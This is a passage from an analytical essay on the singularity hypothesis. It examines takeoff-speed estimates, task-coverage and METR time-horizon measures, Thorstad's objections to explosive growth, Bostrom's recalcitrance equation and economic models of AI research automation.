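| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and raises investment | 5 |
| A large distance is impossible if general AI is easy to train | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The last two rows are medians from many runs of a simulation with different inputs. After allowing for what the simulation left out, Davidson kept a median of three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than about four months and a 10 percent chance of more than twenty years. The range is wide mostly because the distance is uncertain, since biology and the history of machine learning provide only weak evidence about it. If the distance were known, the result would be a fairly clear restatement of the singularity hypothesis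 in calendar time. It would also pass the feedback test, because some of the tasks in the total are AI research tasks.

### Does growth follow from surpassing human abilities?

Davidson thought AI that could automate all cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal. Whether economic growth would also explode depends on what limits it now.

If human thinking is the main limit on economic growth, the key measure is the share of human cognitive abilities that machines have surpassed. Once that share is high enough, people no longer hold growth back, and the economy might double in months or weeks. If thinking is only one limit among many, alongside energy, factories and scientific instruments, surpassing people in more abilities will extend the growth of recent decades without changing its pace much.

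The recent record seems to favour the second view, but it does not show what would happen if machines surpassed people at nearly everything. Machines have been better than people at calculation since about 1950, and their lead is now enormous, yet average growth in world output fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work. If machines do 90 of those hours in no time, the project takes ten hours, so it goes ten times as fast. If they do 99, it goes a hundred times as fast. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore makes the project ten times faster, while going from 0 to 50 percent only doubles its speed. So even if calculators and databases had a modest effect, automating the last few percent of the work could have a large one, unless something other than labour is the limit.

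### Dividing, weighing and judging tasks

A share of tasks seems to have the best scale so far, since it runs from zero to 100 percent and half has a clear meaning. But we can calculate it only after deciding what counts as one task, how much each task matters, and how well the AI has to do it.

Suppose an engineering firm lists its cognitive work as ten tasks. Its staff spend 20,000 hours a year on these tasks, and the firm pays them $1 million for that work. An AI system can do six of the tasks.

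| Task | Hours a year | Wages a year | Can the AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing meetings | 800 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Sorting invoices | 1,600 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Scheduling | 1,600 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Answering routine enquiries | 1,600 | $48,000 | Yes |
| Translating manuals | 1,200 | $42,000 | Yes |
| Writing standard reports | 1,200 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Diagnosing faults | 3,000 | $150,000 | No |
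| Designing products | 4,000 | $260,000 | No |
| Negotiating contracts | 2,000 | $160,000 | No |
| Managing staff | 3,000 | $180,000 | No |

The system covers 60 percent of the tasks by count, 40 percent by hours and 25 percent by wages, and all three figures are correct.

The count also depends on how the firm divides up its work. If it merges transcribing, invoices and scheduling into "clerical work", the AI covers four tasks out of eight, or 50 percent. The share by wages stays at 25 percent, which is a good reason to prefer it. But dividing tasks more finely can change the share by wages too. Suppose designing products includes checking drawings against safety rules, which the AI can do and which accounts for $60,000 of the wages. Listing it separately raises coverage from 25 to 31 percent, although the AI has not improved.

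Coverage also depends on the standard the work must meet. If the firm requires translations and reports to be good enough to send out unchecked, and the system's are not, coverage drops to 40 percent by count and about 15 percent by wages.

Davidson fixed the wage weights at their 2020 values because a firm stops paying people to do a task once AI does it cheaply. If the firm recalculated the weights from its new wage bill, the six automated tasks would have a weight of zero, and coverage would fall to zero because the automation had succeeded. Fixed weights avoid this, but they become less relevant as new tasks appear, which Davidson lists among the weaknesses of his measure. He adds that a share of tasks is hard to measure in practice, that it leaves out how much the AI costs to run, and that whether AI can do a task may depend on whether it already does neighbouring ones.

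Weighting tasks by wages has a clear economic meaning, which partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any weighting of abilities is arbitrary. But hacking and persuading officials account for a tiny share of the world's wages, so a system that did only those two things superbly would have almost no coverage. Someone worried about Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage would need to weight the tasks differently.

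If the AI can do every task on the list, coverage is 100 percent whether it is measured by count, hours or wages. Davidson's end point is therefore fixed, provided that people agree on the list and the standard, but his starting point of 20 percent depends on the weights. The system in the example passed 20 percent long ago by count but has only just passed it by wages.

### Beyond 100 percent

Full coverage resembles Good's idea of a machine that far surpasses people at "all the intellectual activities", but it doesn't require a large margin. A system that does every task about as well as a competent professional has the same 100 percent coverage as one that does every task incomparably better. Even at lower coverage, an AI that translates a manual in a second counts the same as one that barely keeps up with a human translator.

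Coverage also cannot keep accelerating, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. From 25 percent, it can double only twice. The time it takes to rise from 20 to 100 percent measures how quickly AI crosses the human range, but not how AI progresses afterwards.

Davidson also estimated the time from AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional to superintelligence, and expected it to be less than a year. He defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses people "very significantly" at nearly all cognitive tasks, but did not say how much that was. The share of tasks AI could do would already be at its maximum when this stage began, so he based the estimate on research effort and software efficiency instead. AI that could do all the work of researchers would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, and the efficiency of that software was already doubling about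 once a year.

The range of human ability can also be wide. Davidson, making the strongest case he could for a slow takeoff, mentions that machines took decades to cross the full range, including amateurs, in chess, Go and draughts. He suggests that they may have crossed the range of paid professionals much faster, and that only professionals matter for automating jobs. That is plausible, but it means the speed depends partly on which people the machines are compared with.

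### Measuring tasks by length

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success on a task from the time a human expert needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This measure has no fixed maximum, because there can always be a longer task.

On METR's first set of tasks, released in March 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019. Growth since then looks faster. On a revised set, the horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this figure to estimate how fast AI is taking over the tasks of AI research. In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty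 et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These rates mean that horizons grow about threefold, sevenfold and tenfold a year. At the latest rate, they would grow from a working week to a working year in under two years. The task sets differ, which may explain part of the difference between the rates. METR (2026) found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

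Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The longest took 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR said the set could not be used to estimate horizons beyond that. The measure has no ceiling in principle, but extending it requires somebody to keep making longer tasks and finding people to do them.

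In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

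It makes sense that the doubling time is steadier than the horizon. If every human time were 2.3 times too long, a horizon of 40 hours would really be 17, but last year's horizon would shrink by the same factor, so the growth between them would not change. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. An error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for its harder tasks, which might cause such an error.

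Even if task times were measured perfectly, a horizon ten times as long need not be ten times as hard for an AI to reach. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A run of quick doublings may show that AI has become much better, or that it was moving through a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

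### What an infinite horizon would mean

Time horizons can rise forever, but Ord argues that this doesn't mean they can track an intelligence explosion all the way up. He says a horizon behaves much like the average time between mistakes, which can become infinite when accuracy has only reached 100 percent.

A toy calculation shows the connection. Suppose that an AI system has the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, counted in human hours. If its 50 percent horizon is 40 hours, it succeeds at half of the 40-hour tasks. An 8-hour task is a fifth as long, and the chance of getting through it is the fifth root of a half, or 87 percent. If the horizon grows tenfold each year, the success rates change as follows:

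| 50 percent horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 25% | 0.1% |
| 40 hours | 87% | 50% |
| 400 hours | 98.6% | 93% |
| 4,000 hours | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The first column grows tenfold at each step, while the others level off near their upper limits. Success on 8-hour tasks rises by 62 percentage points in the first step and by about one in the last.

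Ord borrows a distinction from physics for infinities of this kind. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates. An infinite time horizon would be like the infinity at the event horizon.

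The tasks in METR's set are also mostly routine professional work on a computer. Ord points out that a system with an infinite horizon on them might still be well behind another system at the same kind of work, if the other could solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Even an endless sequence of tasks that a competent person could finish, given enough time, does not include problems that no person could solve. The horizon therefore goes past 100 percent only in measuring how long systems can work without failing, and a system that does the work brilliantly does not score higher for it.

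### Where to set the pass mark

METR chose a 50 percent success rate for its main figure, but few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Under the constant-failure assumption, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 13 hours and a 99 percent horizon of 35 minutes. "AI can do a week's work" and "AI can do half an hour's work" may therefore both be true of the same system, at different success rates.

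For the original hypothesis, the growth rate matters more than the level, and the pass mark makes little difference to the growth rate. Tadepalli notes that METR's researchers found the same doubling times at pass marks of 50 and 80 percent. With a higher pass mark, a given ability therefore arrives later, but the trend doesn't slow, at least over the range they tested.

Any fixed pass mark also ignores how often people fail. People may succeed at fewer than half of very long tasks, so a model as reliable as people could still have a finite horizon. One alternative is to define the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this method and gets a horizon of more than 800,000 years for Claude Opus 4.5. But if well-paid, motivated people would do about twice as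 well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 36 minutes. The two curves are nearly parallel, so a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way.

The estimated date at which AI reaches the human level was much less sensitive, moving only from early to late 2026. This is some reassurance about estimates of when AI crosses the human range, but it doesn't help measure how far above that range a particular model is.

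For some tasks, it is hard to decide whether an attempt has passed. METR's November update included work that requires the kind of judgement needed to automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

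These failures fit the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe between easily verified and open-ended work. Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check, even with unlimited computing power. The length of a task would then be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. For example, designing a useful evaluation might take an expert a few days, which is within the latest horizon. Yet a system that fails at this every time still has a horizon of a week on tasks that a computer can check.

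## 2024: Thorstad's growth objections and whether a restatement escapes them

METR's time horizons have grown fast for a few years. The singularity hypothesis needs growth that continues while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, and in *Against the singularity hypothesis* Thorstad argues that nobody has given good evidence for this. He has five reasons for doubt:

- Sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is so unusual that it takes very strong evidence to make it credible.
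- Good ideas get harder to find, so each round of improvement takes more research than the last.
- A single component that nobody can speed up is enough to slow down the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits.
- Computing power has grown exponentially, but performance on the tasks people use it for has grown only linearly.

Thorstad says that these reasons put the burden of proof on defenders of the singularity hypothesis, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met it. He doesn't say that they make a singularity impossible. Since he aimed the reasons at growth in intelligence, a claim about growth in something else might escape them, depending on how much each one relies on a scale of intelligence.

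### Linear gains in chess

Of Thorstad's growth objections, the argument from linear gains relies most on a scale of intelligence. Thorstad takes it from a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In every field, exponential increases in computing power had brought linear improvements. Thorstad infers that intelligence grows less than proportionally with hardware, so exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

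For chess and Go, the measure of performance was the Elo rating, which is a logarithm of playing strength. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 100 points multiplies the odds by the fourth root of ten, or about 1.78. Suppose a program rated 2,000 gains 100 points a year, and each new version plays the original, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Year | Elo rating | Odds against the original version | Share of points won |
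|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

For the same games, the rating rises steadily, the odds rise exponentially and the share of points flattens out. Thorstad's argument therefore has the flaw that Ord found in other papers on chess. He asks defenders to justify their scale of intelligence but gives no reason to prefer Elo points to odds.

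The conclusion about hardware changes too. Playing strength grew 1.78-fold a year over those ten years. That is slightly slower than computing power if computing power doubled every year, but faster if it doubled every two years, which is 1.41-fold a year. Measured in Elo points, the gains are less than proportional to computing power in both cases.

Thorstad expected some readers to reject his measures and invited them to suggest others that show consistent exponential growth. Playing strength is one, and the time horizon measure METR published a year later is another. But Thorstad could fairly ask what either has to do with designing better AI.

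Part of Thorstad's objection holds without a scale of intelligence. We can compare the computing power it took to beat a particular grandmaster with the computing power it took to beat the world champion. If each new feat takes many times more computing power than the last, that is a problem for anyone who expects better hardware to produce a series of ever harder feats.

Claims about speed largely avoid this problem, since a program runs twice as fast on hardware that is twice as fast. Claims about the amount of research labour also largely avoid it, because once a program can do a researcher's job, twice the hardware can run twice as many copies. But the problem comes back when we ask what the extra copies achieve.

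In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson 2025), a reply to recent philosophical critics of the hypothesis, a commenter pointed out that doubling the time ChatGPT spends thinking does not make its results twice as good, and that two copies of an AI are not like two researchers with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on different tasks, and imagined duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. Each extra Ava would be as good as the first, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to accept less and less able ones. The commenter agreed that a few extra Avas would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all of her blind spots.

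The commenter's evidence about thinking time is weak, because accuracy on a single question has a ceiling and research has many questions. The worry about blind spots is stronger, because a method that none of the copies would think of stays undiscovered however many copies there are. Counting AI researchers doesn't give us a unit for what they discover.

### Machines 33 million times more intelligent

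Thorstad's strongest use of the scale objection is his challenge about transistors, whose number in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022.

Defenders who think intelligence rises in proportion to hardware must name a sense of "intelligence" in which computers have become more intelligent by as much as their hardware has improved, and then show that intelligence in this sense supports the hypothesis. For example, they must explain why more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and why a machine with a few orders of magnitude more of it than a person would have what Thorstad calls "impressive and godlike powers".

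One response is to measure intelligence by the base-two logarithm of the transistor count, which rose from about 12 to about 37 over 25 doublings. On that scale, computers became roughly three times as intelligent, which sounds more plausible. But another fifty years of exponential hardware growth would add only another 25 points, which is steady progress rather than an explosion.

In a footnote, Thorstad suggests another option, the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for its built-in knowledge and its experience. By that standard, extra transistors do not make a computer more intelligent unless someone also writes a program that learns better. This definition has more to do with designing AI than a transistor count does, but someone still has to choose the range of skills, so the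 problem of weighting remains.

Restating the hypothesis in terms of speed makes the first half of the challenge easy, since computers clearly calculate far faster than they did in 1972. The second half is harder, because all that extra speed did not lead computers to take over the design of computers, and a defender has to explain why the next millionfold increase would. The natural answer is that until recently no program could do the work of a chip designer or an AI researcher, so running programs faster produced no research. This is a good answer, but it relies on which tasks machines can do, because speed would matter only after AI had taken over enough of the tasks of AI research.

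### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The fish near the surface are easy to fool and get caught first, which leaves deeper, warier ones. His examples of falling research productivity come from several fields. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted research dollars in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries' spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Keeping up Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 meant overcoming an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research.

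The finding about drugs doesn't depend much on the measure. Counting each approval as one drug ignores how much good it does, but a new drug would have to do more than forty times as much good as an old one to cancel the decline. The measure matters more for chips. The eighteen-fold figure is the rise in research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip. At one doubling every two years, that number rose about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so researchers in 2014 were adding 3 million times as many transistors a year with 18 times the effort. The research needed for each additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000.

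So ideas got harder to find if we count doublings and much easier to find if we count transistors. Economists have good reason to count doublings, because they want to explain percentage growth, and we can count doublings of any quantity with a true zero. But neither "one more unit" nor "one more doubling" of intelligence has a fixed meaning, so we can't say whether improvements in intelligence itself are getting harder to find.

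For a restatement in terms of research labour, the important comparison is between how fast the work gets harder and how fast the workforce grows. Thorstad's figure for chips allows a calculation. If the research needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. Take the simple speed explosion that Ord credits to Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so that each doubling also doubles the rate at which they work. The table shows how the added difficulty changes it:

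| Doubling | Research needed | Speed of researchers | Years, if difficulty stays constant | Years, if difficulty rises 14 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 2 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All later ones | rising | rising | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 4 | 4.7 |

Diminishing returns of the size Thorstad cites would delay this hypothetical explosion by about eight months. They would stop it only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last. The calculation concerns chips and leaves out the time needed to build factories. In 2025 and 2026, economists tried to estimate the corresponding figure for AI software.

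Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also run into ideas that get harder to find, because the difficulty depends on which ideas are left and not on who is looking for them. He grants that machines might be better at handling large stocks of existing knowledge. He is right that AI researchers would face the same rising difficulty. The calculation allows for that, and the explosion happens anyway because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

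In *Summary*, Harris (2024) condensed Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu to argue the general point that growth can be hyperbolic even when the returns to innovation diminish strongly.

Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since stronger growth assumptions can overcome them. He wanted an argument for those assumptions. That is reasonable, but it means that evidence of diminishing returns has little weight unless it shows how quickly they diminish.

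Sevilla answered that the best economic models of growth and innovation "straightforwardly predict hyperbolic growth" if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can spend economic output on more AI workers. They predict this even though they assume that ideas get harder to find. On this view, it would not be surprising if such AI led to explosive growth.

### Bostrom's growth equation

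Thorstad's fullest discussion of growth assumptions concerns an equation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If optimization power stays high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough, intelligence explodes.

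How fast intelligence, *I*, grows depends on how recalcitrance and effort change with *I*. If recalcitrance is constant and effort rises in proportion to *I*, growth is only exponential, and perhaps slow. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance also falls, in proportion to 1/*I*. He based this on Moore's law combined with advances in software. If a roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each added unit of capacity must take less effort than the last.

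The dates in Bostrom's model follow from this. If human effort is 1 and the clock starts when the AI contributes as much as the humans do, *I* also starts at 1. Total effort is 1 + *I*, and intelligence grows at a rate proportional to (1 + *I*) × *I*. The humans alone would take 18 months to double it. With the AI's help, it doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance weak. Three describe developments that might well happen but need not produce large gains. Engineers could make quick improvements to the first computer emulation of a human brain, but Bostrom himself expects these to run into diminishing returns. They could train a system on the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and is not superintelligent. They could also buy more hardware, but Thorstad thinks this has not produced astronomical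 gains so far. Bostrom's other two suggestions are that one clever software insight might be enough, and that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to apply that reasoning to itself. Thorstad thinks these restate the singularity hypothesis without adding evidence for it.

Thorstad also rejects the appeal to Moore's law. He argues that intelligence did not double every 18 months and that effort was far from constant, since the research needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's equation would not give even exponential growth.

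The objection about effort is not enough to defeat Bostrom's argument. Recalcitrance is effort per unit, and if the unit is a transistor, recalcitrance fell 165,000-fold even though effort rose. It fell roughly in proportion to *I* to the power 0.8 instead of *I*. If AI then supplies effort in proportion to *I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I* to the power 1.8, and any power above 1 takes *I* to infinity at a finite date, as Moravec found. Thorstad's case therefore rests mostly on his claim that intelligence is not proportional to transistors. He is surely right about that, but to say that recalcitrance rose, he has to count doublings of hardware or something like them, just as Bostrom has to count units of capacity to say that it fell.

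Bostrom's equation has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for intelligence. Rescaling intelligence changes what one unit is, which changes both recalcitrance and whether effort rises in proportion to intelligence. If Bostrom had stated the equation in terms of research labour, these would be questions that evidence could answer, such as how many researchers' worth of work the next system would add and how long the system after that would take. Economists' models of an explosion in AI research take this approach by measuring AI's computational efficiency. Ord calls what they describe a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

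Bostrom's claim about strategic power is harder to defend against Thorstad's reply, because Bostrom uses the equation to argue that the transition would be fast enough to produce a single winner.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The bottleneck objection does not depend on a scale of intelligence, because it is about how long each part of the work takes. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make mining, building chip factories and generating electricity thousands of times more efficient overnight. The objection applies fully to claims about speed, economic output and research labour, and also to claims about strategic power if the leader needs factories to turn better designs into weapons.

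Two commenters on Harris disagreed. One argued that the inputs to AI progress can replace each other, so a laboratory short of data could invent methods that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. The other said that Thorstad's argument proves too much, because bottlenecks didn't stop machines from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. Chess and Go are weak examples, because a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for the physical world. The substitution argument is better, but it works only while at least one input remains plentiful. An AI that has run out of both chips and data could still look for better algorithms, but might have no computing power to test them.

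Physical limits don't depend on a scale of intelligence either. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly produces heat that is hard to remove, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits mean growth must slow eventually, but we can't tell from them how far above the human level AI would get first.

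Ord lists several limits that an explosion could run into, some much higher than others. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. An explosion might also stall much earlier because of a weakness in the system that started it or a lack of training data on some subjects.

Only limits below the human level matter to a claim about task coverage, and the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, proves that physics permits human-level performance. We can't tell whether the limits also permit a machine "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", because nobody can say how high that level is.

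### Too strong to prove or too weak to matter

This leaves Thorstad's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before we look at the evidence. How extraordinary a claim about intelligence sounds can depend on the scale. Few people would be surprised to hear that a chess program gained 1,000 points in ten years, but the same gain described as "316 times stronger" sounds like it needs checking.

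A restatement removes this ambiguity but not the need for evidence. World output has never doubled in a year, so a prediction that it will is extraordinary even when stated in dollars. In Thorstad's own cautionary example, world population, having a clear unit did not make extrapolation any safer. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model of hyperbolic growth it reached infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

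A restatement as strong as the original hypothesis inherits its burden of proof, while a weaker one may be easier to support but may no longer lead to the conclusions that made the original important. Thorstad allows for both kinds. He says the argument might work without the concept of general intelligence, as Chalmers proposed, and he separates the hypothesis from "weaker economic claims" that he finds highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

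The discussion under Harris shows how hard it is to agree on which kind a claim belongs to. When Sevilla cited the economic models, Thorstad answered that his paper was about the technological singularity, not the economic one, which most economists consider fringe. Matthew Barnett objected that economists think technological innovation is the main cause of long-term growth, so the two can't be separated so neatly. Thorstad also distinguished accelerating growth, in which the rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, in which it jumps once to a higher level. If the economy went from growing 3 percent a year to 30 percent and stayed there, growth would have accelerated, but there would be no singularity in his sense.

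Sevilla said that accelerating growth was normal for most of human history. Thorstad called this deeply misleading, because past changes were moves from one steady rate to a faster one. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this amounted to saying that growth has accelerated over time. If growth has already accelerated several times, predicting another acceleration is less extraordinary and has a lighter burden of proof. But even on Greenblatt's reading, the earlier accelerations took centuries or longer, so they lend little support to one that takes months.

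Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a definition between the extremes, in which the world economy grows more than tenfold within a decade. That takes about 26 percent growth a year. At the recent rate of 3 percent, output would grow by about a third in ten years. Cotton-Barratt called tenfold growth tame compared with what believers in a singularity predict and wild compared with ordinary forecasts, and thought people might remain firmly in control throughout. Harris thought that even if rapid economic growth happened, showing that AI could overpower humanity would need a further argument.

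Whether a weaker version is good enough depends on the conclusion it has to support, and Thorstad discusses several. Some people expect to survive as digital copies of themselves, and companies already sell them brain preservation. Preserving a living person's brain is fatal, so it makes sense only for someone who expects the necessary technology soon, and a tenfold rise in output would not imply that the technology is near. Others propose windfall clauses, which would commit technology companies to share profits above a certain level. A claim about output supports this proposal as well as one about intelligence does, because the proposal responds to extreme profits, whatever causes them. Bostrom's scenario of a single dominant project is a harder case, because it needs a transition too quick for rivals to catch up. Without one, the argument faces the hurdles that Thorstad set for Carlsmith.

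Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond by explicitly defending a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis. They define the hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, and distinguish weak and strong versions. They argue that the weak version is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety, with better arguments for it and less convincing objections. In announcing the paper, Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote that there are more good arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* took a similar position, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a short burst of self-improvement, with consequences for safety, credible.

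This is a good reply for conclusions about time. If AI progress went ten times as fast for two years, governments and safety researchers would have two years to respond to twenty years of change, even if no machine were a thousand times more intelligent than people. But the reply doesn't extend to every conclusion. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. If he is right, a burst of faster research might produce systems that are extremely good at some things and poor at others, and such systems could be dangerous without having the powers Bostrom described.

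One commenter on Harris asked what evidence would satisfy Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion. Restatements at least make it possible to collect some, because researchers can track how much effort each improvement takes and whether that amount is rising. But Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether a process will explode, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth now, and vice versa. Thorstad made a similar criticism of Chalmers's Turing example, that a single moment can't establish a lasting trend. The criticism also applies to Thorstad's own evidence, because the fall in research productivity in chip-making was measured over a limited range of forty years, when all the researchers were human.

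## 2025 and 2026: growth in the amount of AI research labour

Whether AI researchers could keep ahead of the rising difficulty of AI research depends on how quickly that difficulty rises. Economists and forecasters have tried to estimate this with a model that counts how much research AI systems can do and leaves out how intelligent they are. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) assumed that AI could already do all the work of AI research. They asked whether progress would then accelerate through better software alone, with no additional chips, which would be a software intelligence explosion.

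Leaving out hardware removes one of Thorstad's bottlenecks, the building of factories. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better AI software for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

### How AI labour feeds on itself

The model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how technology grows. For AI, let *A* be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

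d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- δ is the basic productivity of a researcher.
- λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same number of units every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

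With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes the percentage growth rate fall. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply more researchers without any growth in population. Let *C* be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so *L* = *CA*. Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same move for computer hardware. Putting *CA* in place of *L*, as Ord does, gives:

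d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β). Since *C* is fixed, only the last factor changes. If λ is greater than β, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If λ equals β, the rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the returns are 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The threshold is 1, because each doubling of effort must produce at least enough new labour for the next doubling.

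Most papers in this literature use *r* for λ/β, but Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power of *A* in the combined equation. The two quantities always fall on the same side of 1, but they are equal only when β is 1 or λ equals β. When λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, λ/β is 2 and 1 + λ − β is 1.5.

Suppose a laboratory's first doubling of software efficiency after AI takes over the research takes 12 months. The table shows how long each later doubling takes.

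| Doubling | Efficiency reached | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (returns of 2) | λ = β (returns of 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 1 (returns of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 16 | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| 5 | 32 | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 1,024 | 40 months | 120 months | 898 months |

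With returns of 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before. A laboratory that started with 1,000 AI researchers would have about a million after ten doublings whatever the returns, but this would take a little over three years with returns of 2 and 75 years with returns of 0.5. The infinite number of doublings assumes that improvement is continuous, which it cannot be if each loop takes a minimum time.

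### Why the model needs no scale of intelligence

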